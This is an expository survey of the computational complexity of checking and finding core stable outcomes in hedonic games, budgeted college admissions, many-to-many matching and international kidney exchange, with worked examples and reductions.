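Agents so far have cared only about their own friends and enemies. In altruistic hedonic games, which Kerkmann and colleagues introduced, agents also consider how well their friends are doing. All friendships are mutual, and each agent starts from the friend-oriented value of a group: n for each friend in it, minus 1 for each enemy. The agent then combines this with the values of those friends who are in the same group, in one of three ways:

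- Under selfish-first preferences, the agent's own value decides, and the friends' values only break ties.
- Under equal treatment, the agent's own value and the friends' values count equally.
- Under altruistic treatment, the friends' values decide, and the agent's own value only breaks ties.

Each version can use either the average of the values or the lowest one, which makes six models.

In an example from Rothe and Schlotter, whether a coalition blocks depends on the choice of model. Agents a, b and c are friends with each other. Agent d is friends with b, c and e, and e has no other friends. All five are in one group, and the coalition {a, b, c, d} considers leaving e behind. The last two columns give the lowest value among the agent and its friends in the group, which determines the agent's preference under equal treatment based on the lowest value.

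| Agent | Own value, all five | Own value, without e | Lowest value, all five | Lowest value, without e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| b | 14 | 15 | 8 | 9 |
| c | 14 | 15 | 8 | 9 |
| d | 14 | 9 | 2 | 9 |

A selfish-first d refuses because d would lose a friend. Under equal treatment, d agrees because e, the unhappiest of d's friends with a value of 2, stops counting once they are in different groups. All four members gain, so the coalition strongly blocks the partition. It also does so under altruistic treatment based on the lowest value, but not in the other four models. The term "altruistic" is therefore not entirely apt, since an agent can improve its position by leaving an unhappy friend.

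Kerkmann and colleagues had shown that checking is coNP-complete for both selfish-first models. In November 2025, Rothe and Schlotter proved the same for the other four models. Their proofs again start from the clique problem and combine a minimum number of friends with a maximum size. Agents represent the people and the friendships in a network. A blocking coalition must include at least k − 1 friendships for each person it includes, but has room for only k people and the k(k − 1)/2 friendships between them. For k = 4, it has four people and six friendships, which is possible only if all four are friends with each other.

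Rothe and Schlotter leave open whether checking for weak blocks is also coNP-complete in these games. Nobody has yet classified the complexity of deciding whether one of these games has a core stable partition.

### Why existence is harder still

Woeginger proved that the existence problem for additive preferences is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Peters extended this result with a proof that shows how a game can contain both parts of the question, whether there is a partition and whether any coalition blocks it.

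The reduction starts from a list of clauses in two kinds of variables, x and y. The problem is to decide whether the x variables can be set so that no setting of the y variables makes all the clauses true. In the game, a core stable partition must group the agents for each x variable with either a "true" agent or a "false" agent, so the partition records a setting of the x variables. A strongly blocking coalition corresponds to a setting of the y variables.

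Each clause is an agent with a helper worth 30 to it. It can leave the helper for a coalition with two neighbouring clauses, worth 13 each, and agents that represent the variables' settings, worth 5 each if they make the clause true. The neighbours alone are worth only 26, so the clause agent leaves only if at least one agent that makes the clause true brings the total to 31 or more. Since each clause agent also needs its neighbours, either all the clause agents leave or none do. They can all leave only if some setting of the y variables makes every clause true. A core stable partition therefore exists exactly when, for some setting of the x variables, no setting of the y variables makes every clause true.

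The problem remains Σ₂ᵖ-complete even if all values are mutual and each agent cares about at most ten others. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be harder than NP-complete ones, and Peters attributes the extra difficulty here to the potentially very large size of blocking coalitions.

### Searching with an integer program

For a given partition with additive preferences, an integer program can search for a strongly blocking coalition. Let cᵢ = uᵢ(π(i)) be agent i's current value, and suppose all values are whole numbers. The variable xᵢ is 1 if agent i joins the coalition and 0 otherwise. The program looks for values of the variables such that

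Σ xᵢ ≥ 1, summed over all agents i, and

Σ vᵢ(j) xⱼ ≥ cᵢ + 1 − Mᵢ(1 − xᵢ) for every agent i, summed over all j other than i.

The first condition rules out the empty coalition. If agent i joins, the term with Mᵢ disappears, and the second condition requires i's value in the coalition to be at least cᵢ + 1. When all values are whole numbers, this is the same as a strict gain. If i stays out, Mᵢ must be large enough that the condition has no effect. The sum of cᵢ, 1 and the absolute values of all i's negative values is large enough.

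*Core Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games of Low Treewidth* uses a similar program after fixing which of a few central agents join. The constants Mᵢ, a common device in integer programming, remove the need to fix anyone's choice in advance.

In the example with the triangle, a friend is worth 1 and an enemy −6, and everyone's current value is 1. The condition for agent 1 is

x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 6x₅ − 6x₆ ≥ 2 − 14(1 − x₁).

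Setting x₁, x₂ and x₃ to 1 and the rest to 0 satisfies this and the other conditions, and it is the only solution. For 30 agents, the program has 30 variables and 31 conditions. It is short enough to write out in full, but a solver may still need exponential time.

A search for weak blocks uses another 0-1 variable, yᵢ, for each agent and replaces cᵢ + 1 with cᵢ + yᵢ. It also requires that yᵢ ≤ xᵢ for every i and that at least one yᵢ is 1. Every member must then keep at least its current value, and a member with yᵢ = 1 must strictly gain.

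### When the search finds nothing

A solver fixes some variables and checks whether any values of the others could still meet the conditions. If not, it discards every coalition that fits the fixed values, without trying them one by one.

The version of the triangle example in which agents 1 and 3 are enemies is small enough to check by hand. Every member of a strongly blocking coalition now needs at least two friends and no enemies in it. Agent 1's only friends are 2 and 4, who are enemies, so agent 1 can't be a member. Agent 3 can't be one either, because her only friends, 2 and 6, are also enemies. That leaves agent 2 with only one possible friend, agent 5, and agents 4, 5 and 6 have at most one friend each, so none of them can be members. This rules out all 63 coalitions, so the partition is core stable.

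When a solver reports that the program has no solution, it has completed an argument of this kind, possibly in millions of steps. This proves core stability if the program is correct and the solver made no errors, but confirming that may take as long as the original search.

Multiplying all the values by a common denominator turns fractional values into whole numbers and changes nothing else. A common alternative is to replace "greater than" with "greater by at least some small amount". The program then misses any coalition in which a member gains less than that amount, so finding no solution no longer proves that the partition is core stable.

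If the solver runs out of time without finding a coalition, the partition may or may not be core stable. Demeulemeester and Jannik Peters (2024) met this problem in a related search in *Quantifying Core Stability Relaxations in Hedonic Games*. (The proof about existence is by Dominik Peters.) Instead of a coalition, their program looked for agents' values under which a partition that no small coalition blocks is still blocked by a larger one whose members all gain by a given factor. The solver found examples up to certain factors, but beyond these it often could not prove that there were none. The searches suggested where the limit was, and Demeulemeester and Peters then proved a limit mathematically.

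A search that stops early can still rule out some coalitions. For example, if it has checked every coalition that includes agent 1 and found no strong block, then agent 1 is not part of any strong block, though other agents might be.

Testing coalitions at random can show that few of them block, but it can't rule out blocking coalitions entirely. *ε-fractional Core Stability in Hedonic Games* (2023) uses a weaker form of stability, which requires only that a randomly drawn coalition blocks the partition with probability at most ε. Suppose someone draws a million coalitions from a set of thirty agents, with each coalition equally likely, and none of them blocks. They can then be 95% confident that at most about three coalitions in a million block. But there are more than a billion coalitions in total, so about 3,000 could still block. The thirty-agent clique example has only one blocking coalition,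 and a million random draws would have less than a one in a thousand chance of finding it.

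## Colleges with several places and a budget: when pairs no longer suffice

In Gale and Shapley's college admissions problem, each college has a fixed number of places and ranks individual students. A college with three places must also compare groups of students, and economists usually assume that its preferences are responsive. Such a college gains by replacing a student with one it ranks higher, or by filling an empty place with an acceptable student (one it prefers to an empty place).

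A student and a college form a blocking pair if the student prefers the college to what she has, and the college either has an empty place and finds her acceptable or has a student it ranks below her. As with marriages, checking pairs is enough. Suppose a full college could gain by dismissing some students and admitting a group who all want to come. It must dismiss at least as many students as it admits, so each newcomer takes the place of a different dismissed student. If no newcomer ranked above the student she replaced, none of these replacements would help the college, and dismissing anyone else would only hurt it. So at least one newcomer ranks above the student she replaces and forms a blocking pair with the college. A college with an empty place can gain only if some newcomer is acceptable, and that newcomer then forms a blocking pair with it.

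For example, suppose a college with three places has its first, fourth and sixth choices. It might prefer its first, second and ninth choices, but then it would also gain by just replacing the sixth with the second.

### Students who stay where they are

The students whom a college keeps do not gain from such a deviation. They therefore rule out a strong block if its definition requires every member of the coalition to gain and every partner of a member to belong to the coalition. Biró and Csáji (2024) give essentially this example in *Strong core and Pareto-optimality in the multiple partners matching problem*. A college has two places but only one student, Nina. Omar would like the other place, and the college finds him acceptable but ranks Nina higher. The college and Omar cannot strongly block without Nina, because the college would lose the student it prefers. If Nina joins them, she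 gains nothing, so the block is only weak. The matching is therefore core stable, although Omar and the college both want him to have the empty place.

One solution is to use weak blocks. Biró and Csáji credit Roth and Sotomayor with the result that, with responsive preferences and no ties, the strictly core stable matchings are exactly those with no blocking pair and no unacceptable partners. Another solution is to leave Nina out of the coalition and let the college keep her without her consent. The college and the students who move are then strictly better off, while those who stay are indifferent. The model of colleges with budgets uses the second approach.

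### Wages and a budget

In *Weighted Matching Markets with Budget Constraints*, Hamada, Ismaili and colleagues (2017) replace a college's fixed number of places with a fixed budget, which may pay for scholarships or the salaries of young researchers, for example. Students rank combinations of a college and a wage, and prefer a higher wage at the same college. A college has no preference about how much it spends, as long as it stays within its budget.

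Let μ(s) be student s's college and wage, and μ(c) the set of students at college c. A college c and a group S of students block μ if the college can keep some set K of its current students and offer each s in S a wage wₛ such that

- every s in S prefers college c at wage wₛ to μ(s),
- c prefers K and S together to μ(c), and
- the wages of everyone in K and S add up to at most c's budget.

A matching is coalitionally stable if it has no such block, and pairwise stable if it has no such block in which S contains only one student. In both cases the college may dismiss any number of students.

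Suppose a college with a budget of 10 employs Uma, who earns a wage of 6 and is worth 6 to the college. Vera and Walt are unemployed, and each would work there for a wage of 5 and be worth 5 to the college.

| The college employs | Total wages | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Uma | 6 | 6 |
| Uma and one newcomer | 11, over budget | |
| one newcomer | 5 | 5 |
| Vera and Walt | 10 | 10 |

Neither newcomer can form a blocking pair with the college, because the college cannot afford either one alongside Uma and would be worse off replacing her with just one of them. But the college and both newcomers together block the matching. Uma's wage of 6 and the unspent 4 are enough to pay them both. The argument for checking only pairs fails here because two newcomers can replace one student.

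Economists call a college's preferences substitutable if any student it would choose from a pool is one it would still choose after other students left the pool. Responsive preferences with a fixed number of places are always substitutable. Here they are not, because the college would choose Vera if Uma, Vera and Walt were all available, but not if Walt were missing. Nguyen, Nguyen and Teytelboym (2021), in *Stability in matching markets with complex constraints*, find that substitutability also fails when a college has limits on several resources at once.

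A blocking coalition never needs more than one college. In a fuller journal version of the budget paper, Ismaili, Hamada and colleagues (2019) point out that students do not care who else is at their college and colleges do not care about each other. So if several colleges and their new students can all gain by deviating together, each college and its new students can gain by deviating without the others.

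### Filling a knapsack

Suppose a college values a group of students at the sum of its values for the individual students. The candidates for a blocking group are its current students, at their present wages, and every other student who would come, each at the lowest wage that would attract them. The college can block exactly when the most valuable group of candidates it can afford within its budget is worth more to it than its current group.

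This is the knapsack problem, in which someone packs a bag with the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. Here the wages are the weights and the budget is the limit. If all wages are whole numbers, a standard method goes through the candidates one at a time and records the best value for each possible amount of spending. For n candidates and a budget of b, this takes on the order of nb steps. If the budget is a million euros and wages are multiples of 100 euros, b is 10,000 when counted in units of 100 euros, so a thousand candidates require about ten million steps.

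In general, though, nb is not polynomial in the length of the input. Writing a budget with twenty digits instead of ten makes the input barely longer, but the number of possible amounts grows ten-billion-fold. Hamada and colleagues proved that checking coalitional stability is coNP-complete, even with one college. They used the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some numbers from a list add up to a given target:

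1. Set the college's budget equal to the target.
2. For each number on the list, create a student with no job whose wage and value both equal that number.
3. Let the college employ one other student, whose wage and value are both half a unit below the target.

Since the numbers are whole, the college can gain only by spending its budget exactly. Suppose the numbers are 4, 7 and 9. If the target is 13, the present student is worth 12.5, and the students for 4 and 9 can replace her, so they block the matching. If the target is 12, the present student is worth 11.5. The best alternative the college can afford is the students for 4 and 7, who are worth only 11 together, so the matching is stable.

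### When no matching is stable

A market with budgets may have no coalitionally stable matching. In an example by Hamada and colleagues, college A has a budget of 2 and college B a budget of 1. Student 1 costs 2, which only A can afford, and is worth 4 to either college. Students 2 and 3 cost 1 each and are worth 3 and 2 respectively. Students 1 and 2 prefer A to B, student 3 prefers B to A, and all three prefer either college to being unmatched.

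| At A | At B | Who blocks |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | anyone affordable, or nobody | A and student 1 |
| 2 or 3, but not both | anyone else affordable, or nobody | A and student 1 |
| 2 and 3 | nobody | B and student 3 |
| 1 | 3 or nobody | B and student 2 |
| 1 | 2 | A with students 2 and 3 |

The matching in the last row is pairwise stable, but A can replace student 1 with two cheaper students who are together worth 5.

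Deciding whether a coalitionally stable matching exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The proof uses a version of the subset-sum problem with two lists of numbers, where the question is whether some choice from the first list makes it impossible to reach the target exactly by adding numbers from the second.

In the matching market, a central college has a budget equal to the target. It values the students for the first list above all others, but they prefer another college, which pays them nothing and is indifferent to having them. Those already at the other college therefore don't want to move, and that college has no reason to take those who want to leave the central college. So any set of first-list students that the central college can afford can stay there without creating a block.

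The students for the second list all want to work at the central college, which hires them to spend as much of its remaining budget as possible. If it cannot reach the target exactly, it has at least one unit left and can hire student 1 from the previous example for half a unit. Student 1 likes this job best, and without him students 2 and 3 can each have their first choice. If the central college can reach the target exactly, it cannot keep student 1, so he returns to the example and makes the whole market unstable.

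For example, suppose the first list contains only 3 and the second contains 4 and 7. If the target is 7, the college can always reach it, by adding 4 if it has the student for 3 and by taking 7 if it doesn't, so no matching is stable. If the target is 8, no choice reaches it, so a stable matching exists.

Hamada and colleagues show that this two-list problem is itself Σ₂ᵖ-complete by encoding logical formulas as long numbers. Each variable and clause has its own digit, and the base is large enough that no digit carries over into the next.

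Aziz, Baychkov and Biró found that in a model of summer internships with limited funding, a stable matching may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-complete.

### Smaller coalitions and types of student

Communication may be too limited for large groups of students to organise a deviation, so Ismaili and colleagues consider blocks with at most two students. Deciding whether a stable matching exists is still NP-hard, even when all the numbers are small.

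They also state that checking a given matching becomes polynomial, but this seems to require a limit on dismissals too. Suppose a college spends its whole budget on students who are each worth exactly their wage, and a newcomer with a wage of 100 would be worth 100.5. If wages are whole numbers, the college gains by hiring her only if it can dismiss students whose wages total exactly 100. Finding those students is the subset-sum problem again, even though the coalition contains only one student.

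A more useful restriction is to divide students into types, such as graduates, new doctors and experienced doctors. Every college pays higher types more and prefers any acceptable student of a higher type to one of a lower type. A pairwise stable matching then always exists. Without types it may not, because a college might prefer a lower-paid student to a higher-paid one.

Hamada and colleagues find a pairwise stable matching by running deferred acceptance for one type at a time, starting with the highest. Each round uses the money left over from earlier ones. Students apply for their favourite combination of college and wage, then for the next if they are rejected. If a college rejects a student at some wage, it has too little money left for her after its commitments to students who cost at least as much. It would have to dismiss one of them to hire her, but it ranks them at least as high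 as her. The method runs in polynomial time, and no student can gain by misreporting preferences.

In the three-student example, A hires student 1 in the first round and has no money left. In the second round, B hires student 2 and turns down student 3. The result is the pairwise stable matching that A and students 2 and 3 can block. The college with a budget of 10 would likewise hire Uma and then could not afford either of the others.

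Hamada and colleagues argue that ruling out blocking pairs is what matters in practice, because a student would struggle to identify a profitable deviation involving other students. This argument is less convincing for colleges, since a college with a list of applicants could easily notice that two of them together would cost less than its budget and be worth more than its present student. With types, checking for larger blocks is still coNP-complete. According to a footnote in the 2017 paper, the existence result extends to typed markets, but the journal version treats this as an open question.

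*Near-Feasible Stable Matchings with Budget Constraints*, by Kawase and Iwasaki, takes a different approach and lets colleges exceed their budgets to some extent.

### When both sides have several partners

Many consultants have several clients, and each client may hire several consultants. Echenique and Oviedo (2006), in *A theory of stability in many-to-many matching markets*, also give the example of Argentina, where 35% of teachers worked in more than one school.

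Even a few people with two jobs can affect everyone else. In one example, a sought-after researcher wants to work in her home town but would also accept a second post at the top university. If she may hold both, the top university hires her and lets somebody go. That person moves to the second-best university, which lets somebody else go, and so on down the ranking.

When both sides can have several partners, checking pairs may not be enough even without budgets. In an example from Biró and Csáji, four consultants (a, b, c and d) and four firms (x, y, z and w) can each have up to two partners:

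| Consultant | Ranking | Firm | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | x, z, w, y | x | b, c, d, a |
| b | y, z, w, x | y | a, c, d, b |
| c | x, y | z | a, b |
| d | x, y | w | a, b |

Preferences over groups are lexicographic. An agent compares two groups by looking at the partners who are in only one of them, and prefers the group that contains the best of these. The best partner therefore matters most, then the second best.

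In the only pairwise stable matching, a and b each work for both z and w, and c and d each work for both x and y. Consultant a would like to work for x, but x ranks a last. Firm x would like to hire b, but b ranks x last. Similarly, b would like to work for y, but y does not want b, and y would like to hire a, but a does not want y.

All four can nevertheless gain if a and b both switch to x and y. Each then gets their first choice and accepts their last choice along with it. Nobody on this cycle would accept the new contract they rank last on its own, so no pair blocks, but {a, b, x, y} is a strongly blocking coalition.

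Echenique and Oviedo call this an acceptance-rejection cycle. They prove that if all preferences are substitutable, any coalition that blocks a pairwise stable matching must contain such a cycle. These cycles are impossible in college admissions because a student can attend only one college, so she cannot accept her last choice in return for also getting her first.

### Keeping partners outside the coalition

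After the four deviate, c, d, z and w have no partners. The new matching is the only strictly core stable one, but consultant a and z form a blocking pair, because a would rather work for z than for y and z has nobody.

This pair does not block under the core definition, which requires all of a member's partners to belong to the coalition. Consultant a wants to keep x, so x must join. Firm x will not give up b, b will not give up y, and y will not give up a. Consultant a therefore keeps both x and y and has no room for z.

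*Setwise stability*, which Roth introduced in 1984, requires only the people who form new links to join. For a coalition T that would switch from μ to ν, the two definitions differ in one condition:

- in the core, ν(i) ⊆ T for every i in T;
- in a setwise block, ν(i) \ μ(i) ⊆ T for every i in T.

Here μ(i) and ν(i) are i's sets of partners before and after the deviation, and ν(i) \ μ(i) is the set of new ones. In a setwise block, every member strictly gains and none wants to drop any of their partners after the deviation. A matching is setwise stable if it has no such block and nobody wants to drop any of their current partners.

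| | a and b with z and w, c and d with x and y | a and b with x and y, the others alone |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking pair | none | a and z |
| Block in the sense of the core | a, b, x and y | none |
| Setwise block | a, b, x and y | a and z |

Every blocking pair is also a setwise block, so a setwise stable matching must be pairwise stable. Since the only pairwise stable matching in this example has a setwise block, no matching here is setwise stable.

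The core's condition can prevent someone from ending a contract. In an example from Echenique and Oviedo with three firms and three workers, each agent has two partners and would rather have only one of them. A firm that wants to fire a worker must bring the worker it keeps into the coalition. That worker must bring in her other firm, and so on, until the coalition includes the worker the first firm wants to fire. She would be worse off, so the matching is in the core.

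Biró and Csáji defend the core by pointing out that agents may care about their partners' partners. Their example, which predates Russia's invasion of Ukraine, is the Nord Stream 2 pipeline, through which Russia wanted to sell gas directly to Germany instead of through Ukraine. Germany and Ukraine were not trading with each other directly, but both were strong partners of the United States, so Germany might refuse a deal that would hurt Ukraine. Setwise stability seems more suitable where contracts are separate, since a consultant doesn't normally need one client's permission to replace another.

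A group's deviation may also not last. After a, b, x and y have switched, a can gain again by replacing y with z. *Credible Group-Deviation in Multi-Partner Matching Problems* (2003) counts only deviations that a group could carry out, and finds that stability against them is equivalent to pairwise stability if, for example, preferences on both sides are responsive.

Echenique and Oviedo instead ask when setwise and pairwise stability coincide, and show that they do if one side has substitutable preferences and the other has *strongly* substitutable ones. Strong substitutability means that an agent who would choose a partner from one group would also choose that partner if they were added to any worse group. Consultant a violates this condition because she prefers x and y to z and w, and would keep y alongside x, but would not choose y if z and w were available.

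### Searching for a strict core

Biró and Csáji show that under lexicographic preferences a market may have no strictly core stable matching. Their example has twelve agents, four of whom can have two partners. Smaller deviations rule out every matching except one, which the four agents block with a cycle like the one above. Deciding whether a strictly core stable matching exists is NP-hard, even if no agent can have more than two partners.

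Checking that a given matching has no blocking coalition is coNP-complete for both weak and strong blocks. For strong blocks, the proof first reduces from exact cover by 3-sets to show that it is hard to tell whether another matching would make *every* agent better off. It then adds one agent to each side and gives every original agent room for one more partner. Each added agent is the first choice of all the original agents on the opposite side and is already matched to all of them. The two added agents rank each other last and are not matched to each other.

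Any member of a strongly blocking coalition must keep their first choice, so the coalition includes a new agent. Each of the two new agents can gain only by adding the other and keeping everyone else, so the coalition contains the whole market. It exists exactly when all the original agents can gain at the same time.

Finding a strictly core stable matching becomes easy if some agents can exceed their limit by one partner. In a method based on top trading cycles, each agent with room left points to their favourite among the others with room left, excluding partners they already have. Agents on a cycle become partners with both their neighbours, or with each other if the cycle has only two agents. An agent with room for one partner may therefore get two, but nobody exceeds their limit by more than one. The result is strictly core stable for the adjusted limits.

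In the example with four consultants and four firms, a points to x, x to b, b to y and y to a. The method therefore finds the strictly core stable matching without raising anyone's limit.

The outcome is different if agents first want as many acceptable partners as possible, and then the best possible *worst* partner. Consultant a would then refuse to exchange z and w for x and y, because y is her last choice. Biró and Csáji prove that under these preferences every pairwise stable matching is strictly core stable, so deferred acceptance finds one quickly. Checking an arbitrary matching for weak blocks is still coNP-complete. Biró and Csáji leave open whether a two-sided market with lexicographic preferences always has a matching that no coalition strongly blocks.

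## Countries that pool kidney exchanges: when each player controls many patients

In the kidney exchanges described so far, each agent was one patient with a donor. When countries merge their exchange programmes, each country acts for all of its patients. Benedek, Biró and colleagues (2023), in *Partitioned Matching Games for International Kidney Exchange*, give three examples: Austria and the Czech Republic, the three Scandinavian countries, and a southern group of Spain, Portugal and Italy. More mergers may follow. EURO-KEP's *European Kidney Paired Exchange Programme* (2025) describes an EU-funded project to build shared matching software and run pilot exchanges. In November 2026 the European Parliament voted to have the European Commission study whether a Europe-wide system is feasible, as Roth (2026) reported in *Towards EU-wide international kidney exchange (another step forward)*.

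A country may leave such a programme, alone or with others, if it could treat more of its patients that way. Király and Mészáros-Karkus (2019), in *Complexity of the NTU International Matching Game*, model this with a graph. Each node is a patient with a donor, and an edge joins two nodes if each donor could give a kidney to the other's patient. The model allows only two-way swaps, so a plan is a matching, in which each patient takes part in at most one swap. Write Vᵢ for the set of country i's patients and V(M) for the set of patients who get a kidney under the matching M. Country i's utility is then

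uᵢ(M) = |V(M) ∩ Vᵢ|,

the number of its own patients who get a kidney. The country does not mind which of them do.

A coalition S of countries strongly blocks M if some matching M′ that uses only their patients gives uᵢ(M′) > uᵢ(M) for every i in S. It weakly blocks M if, under some matching M′ that uses only their patients, no member of S has fewer patients treated than under M and at least one has more.

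Suppose country X has patients x1 and x2, country Y has y1 and y2, and country Z has only z1. The possible swaps are x1–z1, x1–y1 and x2–y2.

| Swaps in the plan | X's patients treated | Y's | Z's | Blocked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1–z1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | X and Y, strongly |
| x1–z1 and x2–y2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | X and Y, weakly |
| x1–y1 and x2–y2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | nobody |

Without Z, X and Y can make two swaps and treat all four of their patients. Both would gain from this compared with the first plan, but only Y would gain compared with the second, because X already has both patients treated. No other coalition strongly blocks the second plan either, because Y and Z cannot swap with each other, so the plan is core stable. The third plan is strictly core stable, since z1 can get a kidney only by replacing y1 in the swap with x1. The second and third plans each treat four patients, but the second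 treats z1 and the third treats y1.

A single country can also block. Suppose two of its patients could swap with each other, but the plan has one of them swap with a foreign patient and leaves the other without a kidney. The country would get two transplants instead of one by arranging the swap at home. Csáji, Király and Mészáros-Karkus (2024), in *The NTU Partitioned Matching Game for International Kidney Exchange Programs*, note that American hospitals often withhold patients who are easy to match, and that European countries often share only those they could not match at home.

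### A search within a search

A computer can test a matching by going through the coalitions of countries and checking whether each one has a matching that would make all its members better off. A coalition may have an enormous number of possible matchings, but the computer doesn't need to try them all.

Suppose a country has ten patients and the present plan treats six. To gain, it needs at least seven treated, so it can leave at most three without a swap. Csáji and colleagues use this to turn the inner search into the problem of finding a perfect matching, which leaves no node without a partner:

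1. For each country in the coalition, add one dummy node for every patient it can leave out.
2. Link each dummy to all of that country's patients and to all the other dummies.
3. If the total number of nodes is odd, add one more dummy, linked only to the other dummies.

In a perfect matching of this larger graph, any patient without a real swap is paired with one of their own country's dummies, so no country has too many patients left out. Conversely, if a suitable set of swaps exists, dummies can pair with the leftover patients, and the spare dummies can pair with each other. With n patients, a standard algorithm finds a perfect matching, or shows that none exists, in O(n^2.5) steps.

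For the plan with only x1–z1, X can leave nobody out and gets no dummy, while Y can leave out one patient and gets one dummy. That makes five nodes, so a second dummy is added to make the number even. The perfect matching pairs x1 with y1, x2 with y2, and the two dummies with each other. The first two pairs are the real swaps that X and Y use to block the plan.

To look for weak blocks, the computer takes each member of a coalition in turn and requires one more treated patient for that country and no fewer for the others. For m countries, the whole check takes on the order of 2ᵐn^2.5 steps for strong blocks and 2ᵐn^3.5 for weak ones, which is polynomial when the number of countries is fixed. The check is practical for international programmes, which usually have three to eight countries and so at most 255 coalitions. But with thirty hospitals as the players, there are again too many coalitions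 to try.

The inner search is fast only because the model is limited to two-way swaps. If three-way exchanges are also allowed, even finding the plan that treats the most patients is NP-hard.

### Three countries that cannot agree

A core stable matching may not exist. Király and Mészáros-Karkus give an example by Zsuzsanna Jankó in which three countries, A, B and C, have seven patients each. The patients fall into five groups, and two patients can swap if and only if they are in the same group.

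| Group | A's patients | B's patients | C's patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every group has an odd number of patients, so at least one patient in each goes untreated, and a plan can treat at most 16 of the 21. The two countries with the fewest treated patients then have at most ten treated patients between them. Each has at least four, because any country can treat four by itself.

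Any two countries can treat 12 of their 14 patients without the third. A and B, for example, each have two patients in group 3 and one in each of groups 4 and 5, all of whom they can treat. Together they also have three patients in group 1 and three in group 2. They must leave out one from each of these two groups but can choose whose, so they can divide the 12 as six and six or as seven and five. If a plan treats five patients from each of the two worst-off countries, both can move up to six. If it treats four from one and six from the other, they can move up to five and seven. If it treats fewer than ten from the two in total, six each is better for both. Every plan therefore has a pair of countries that strongly blocks it.

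### Counting odd groups

When the number of countries is not fixed, checking a matching is coNP-complete. Király and Mészáros-Karkus prove this using groups like Jankó's, in which any two patients can swap and each country has one or two patients. A coalition can treat all its patients in a group if their number is even. If the number is odd, one patient goes without, and the coalition can choose which member country that patient comes from. Countries with two patients in the group don't affect whether the number is odd, so only those with one matter.

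The game can therefore be rewritten as a hypergraph, which is like a graph except that an edge can contain any number of points. Each group of patients becomes a point, and each country becomes an edge containing the points where it has exactly one patient. Each country also has an allowance, equal to the number of patients it has without a kidney under M, minus one. This is how many it can leave out and still gain. A coalition strongly blocks M exactly when

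(number of points that lie in an odd number of its edges) ≤ (sum of its members' allowances).

The proof uses this inequality to encode 1-in-3 satisfiability, an NP-complete problem. Each clause lists three conditions, such as "p is true" or "q is false", and the question is whether the variables can be set so that exactly one condition in every clause holds.

Each clause becomes a clause country with an allowance of 2 and three condition countries with no allowance. The clause country shares two points with each condition country, and the three condition countries have six other points in common. If the clause country is in the coalition, the number of odd points depends on how many condition countries join it:

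| Condition countries that join | Odd points shared with the clause country | Odd points common to the conditions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Exactly two condition countries must join, because only a total of 2 fits the allowance. The condition country that stays out represents the condition that holds.

Each variable has a similar set of countries, including one for "true" and one for "false", and exactly one of those two can join. These choices use up all the allowances, so if two countries share a point that no other country has, they must either both join or both stay out. Some of these shared points tie each condition country to the variable setting that makes its condition fail. Others link the clauses to each other, and the variables too, so a coalition cannot deal with only some of them. A strongly blocking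 coalition therefore exists exactly when the variables can be set as required.

For weak blocks, a country's allowance is the full number of its patients without a kidney, and the number of odd points must be strictly less than the sum of the allowances. Király and Mészáros-Karkus adapt the construction by giving one variable's country an extra unit of allowance and adding a country that can never join a block. Checking strict core stability is therefore also coNP-complete.

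### Countries with three patients

The countries in this proof are large, since each has a patient in every group. Csáji and colleagues later proved that both kinds of check remain coNP-complete even if no country has more than three patients.

The reduction for strong blocks is from exact cover by 3-sets. Each element becomes a country, and these countries form a line. A country in the middle of the line has three patients: one can swap with the country before it, one with the country after it, and the third with neither. Such a country gains only if all three patients get a kidney, which requires both its neighbours to join. So if one element country joins a block, they all do.

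Each triple also becomes a country with three patients. Two of them have swaps with a partner country, which will not join a blocking coalition because all its patients are already treated. The triple's country can gain only if its three patients swap with the three patients who represent the triple's elements. A strongly blocking coalition must therefore consist of all the element countries and the countries for a set of triples that contains every element exactly once.

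### Countries with two patients

If every country has two patients, checking is easy again. Csáji and colleagues compare this case to couples who meet to play squash, where each couple wants as many of its members as possible to play someone they like.

Suppose a coalition blocks a matching by switching to M′. Draw the swaps in M′ and a link between the two patients of each country in the coalition. The drawing splits into cycles and paths that alternate between swaps and country links. On a cycle, every country has both patients treated. On a path, the two countries at the ends have one treated and the rest have two. Each cycle or path can go ahead without the others, much as a house swap splits into trading cycles. A matching is therefore core stable unless there is

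- a cycle of countries that each have at most one patient treated now, or
- a path whose end countries have nobody treated now and whose other countries have at most one.

Király and Mészáros-Karkus show how to look for both in polynomial time. They also prove that a core stable matching always exists. An algorithm can find one by picking any alternating cycle, making its swaps, setting its countries aside, and repeating until no cycles are left. It then finds a largest possible matching that still treats everyone treated so far.

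No cycle can block the result. Suppose a path of k countries blocks it. The path contains k − 1 swaps, and its patients take part in at most k − 2 of the current swaps, because the end countries have none and the others have at most one each. Replacing these swaps with those on the path would give a larger matching. This is impossible because the matching is already as large as possible, so no path can block it either.

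A strictly core stable matching may still not exist. If two patients can each swap only with the same third patient, and all three come from different countries, the two are in the same position as the two workers who wanted the same job. Csáji and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether a strictly core stable matching exists when countries have two patients, a problem the 2019 report had left open.

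Their algorithm can also find the lowest-cost strictly core stable matching when swaps have different costs. For core stable matchings, the same problem is NP-hard, even with one patient per country. A matching is then core stable if every possible swap involves at least one patient who already gets a kidney. Finding a small set of patients that includes at least one from every swap is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete. Strict core stability instead amounts to treating at least a certain number of patients in each of several separate sets, which the method with dummy nodes can handle.

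### When a stable plan exists

Whether a matching is stable depends only on how many of each country's patients it treats. With a fixed number of countries, a computer can therefore try every combination of numbers and check whether it is achievable and stable. It can limit the search to the largest matchings, because for any smaller matching, some largest matching treats all the same patients and more. If three countries have a hundred patients each, this leaves at most 10,201 combinations, since the first two numbers determine the third.

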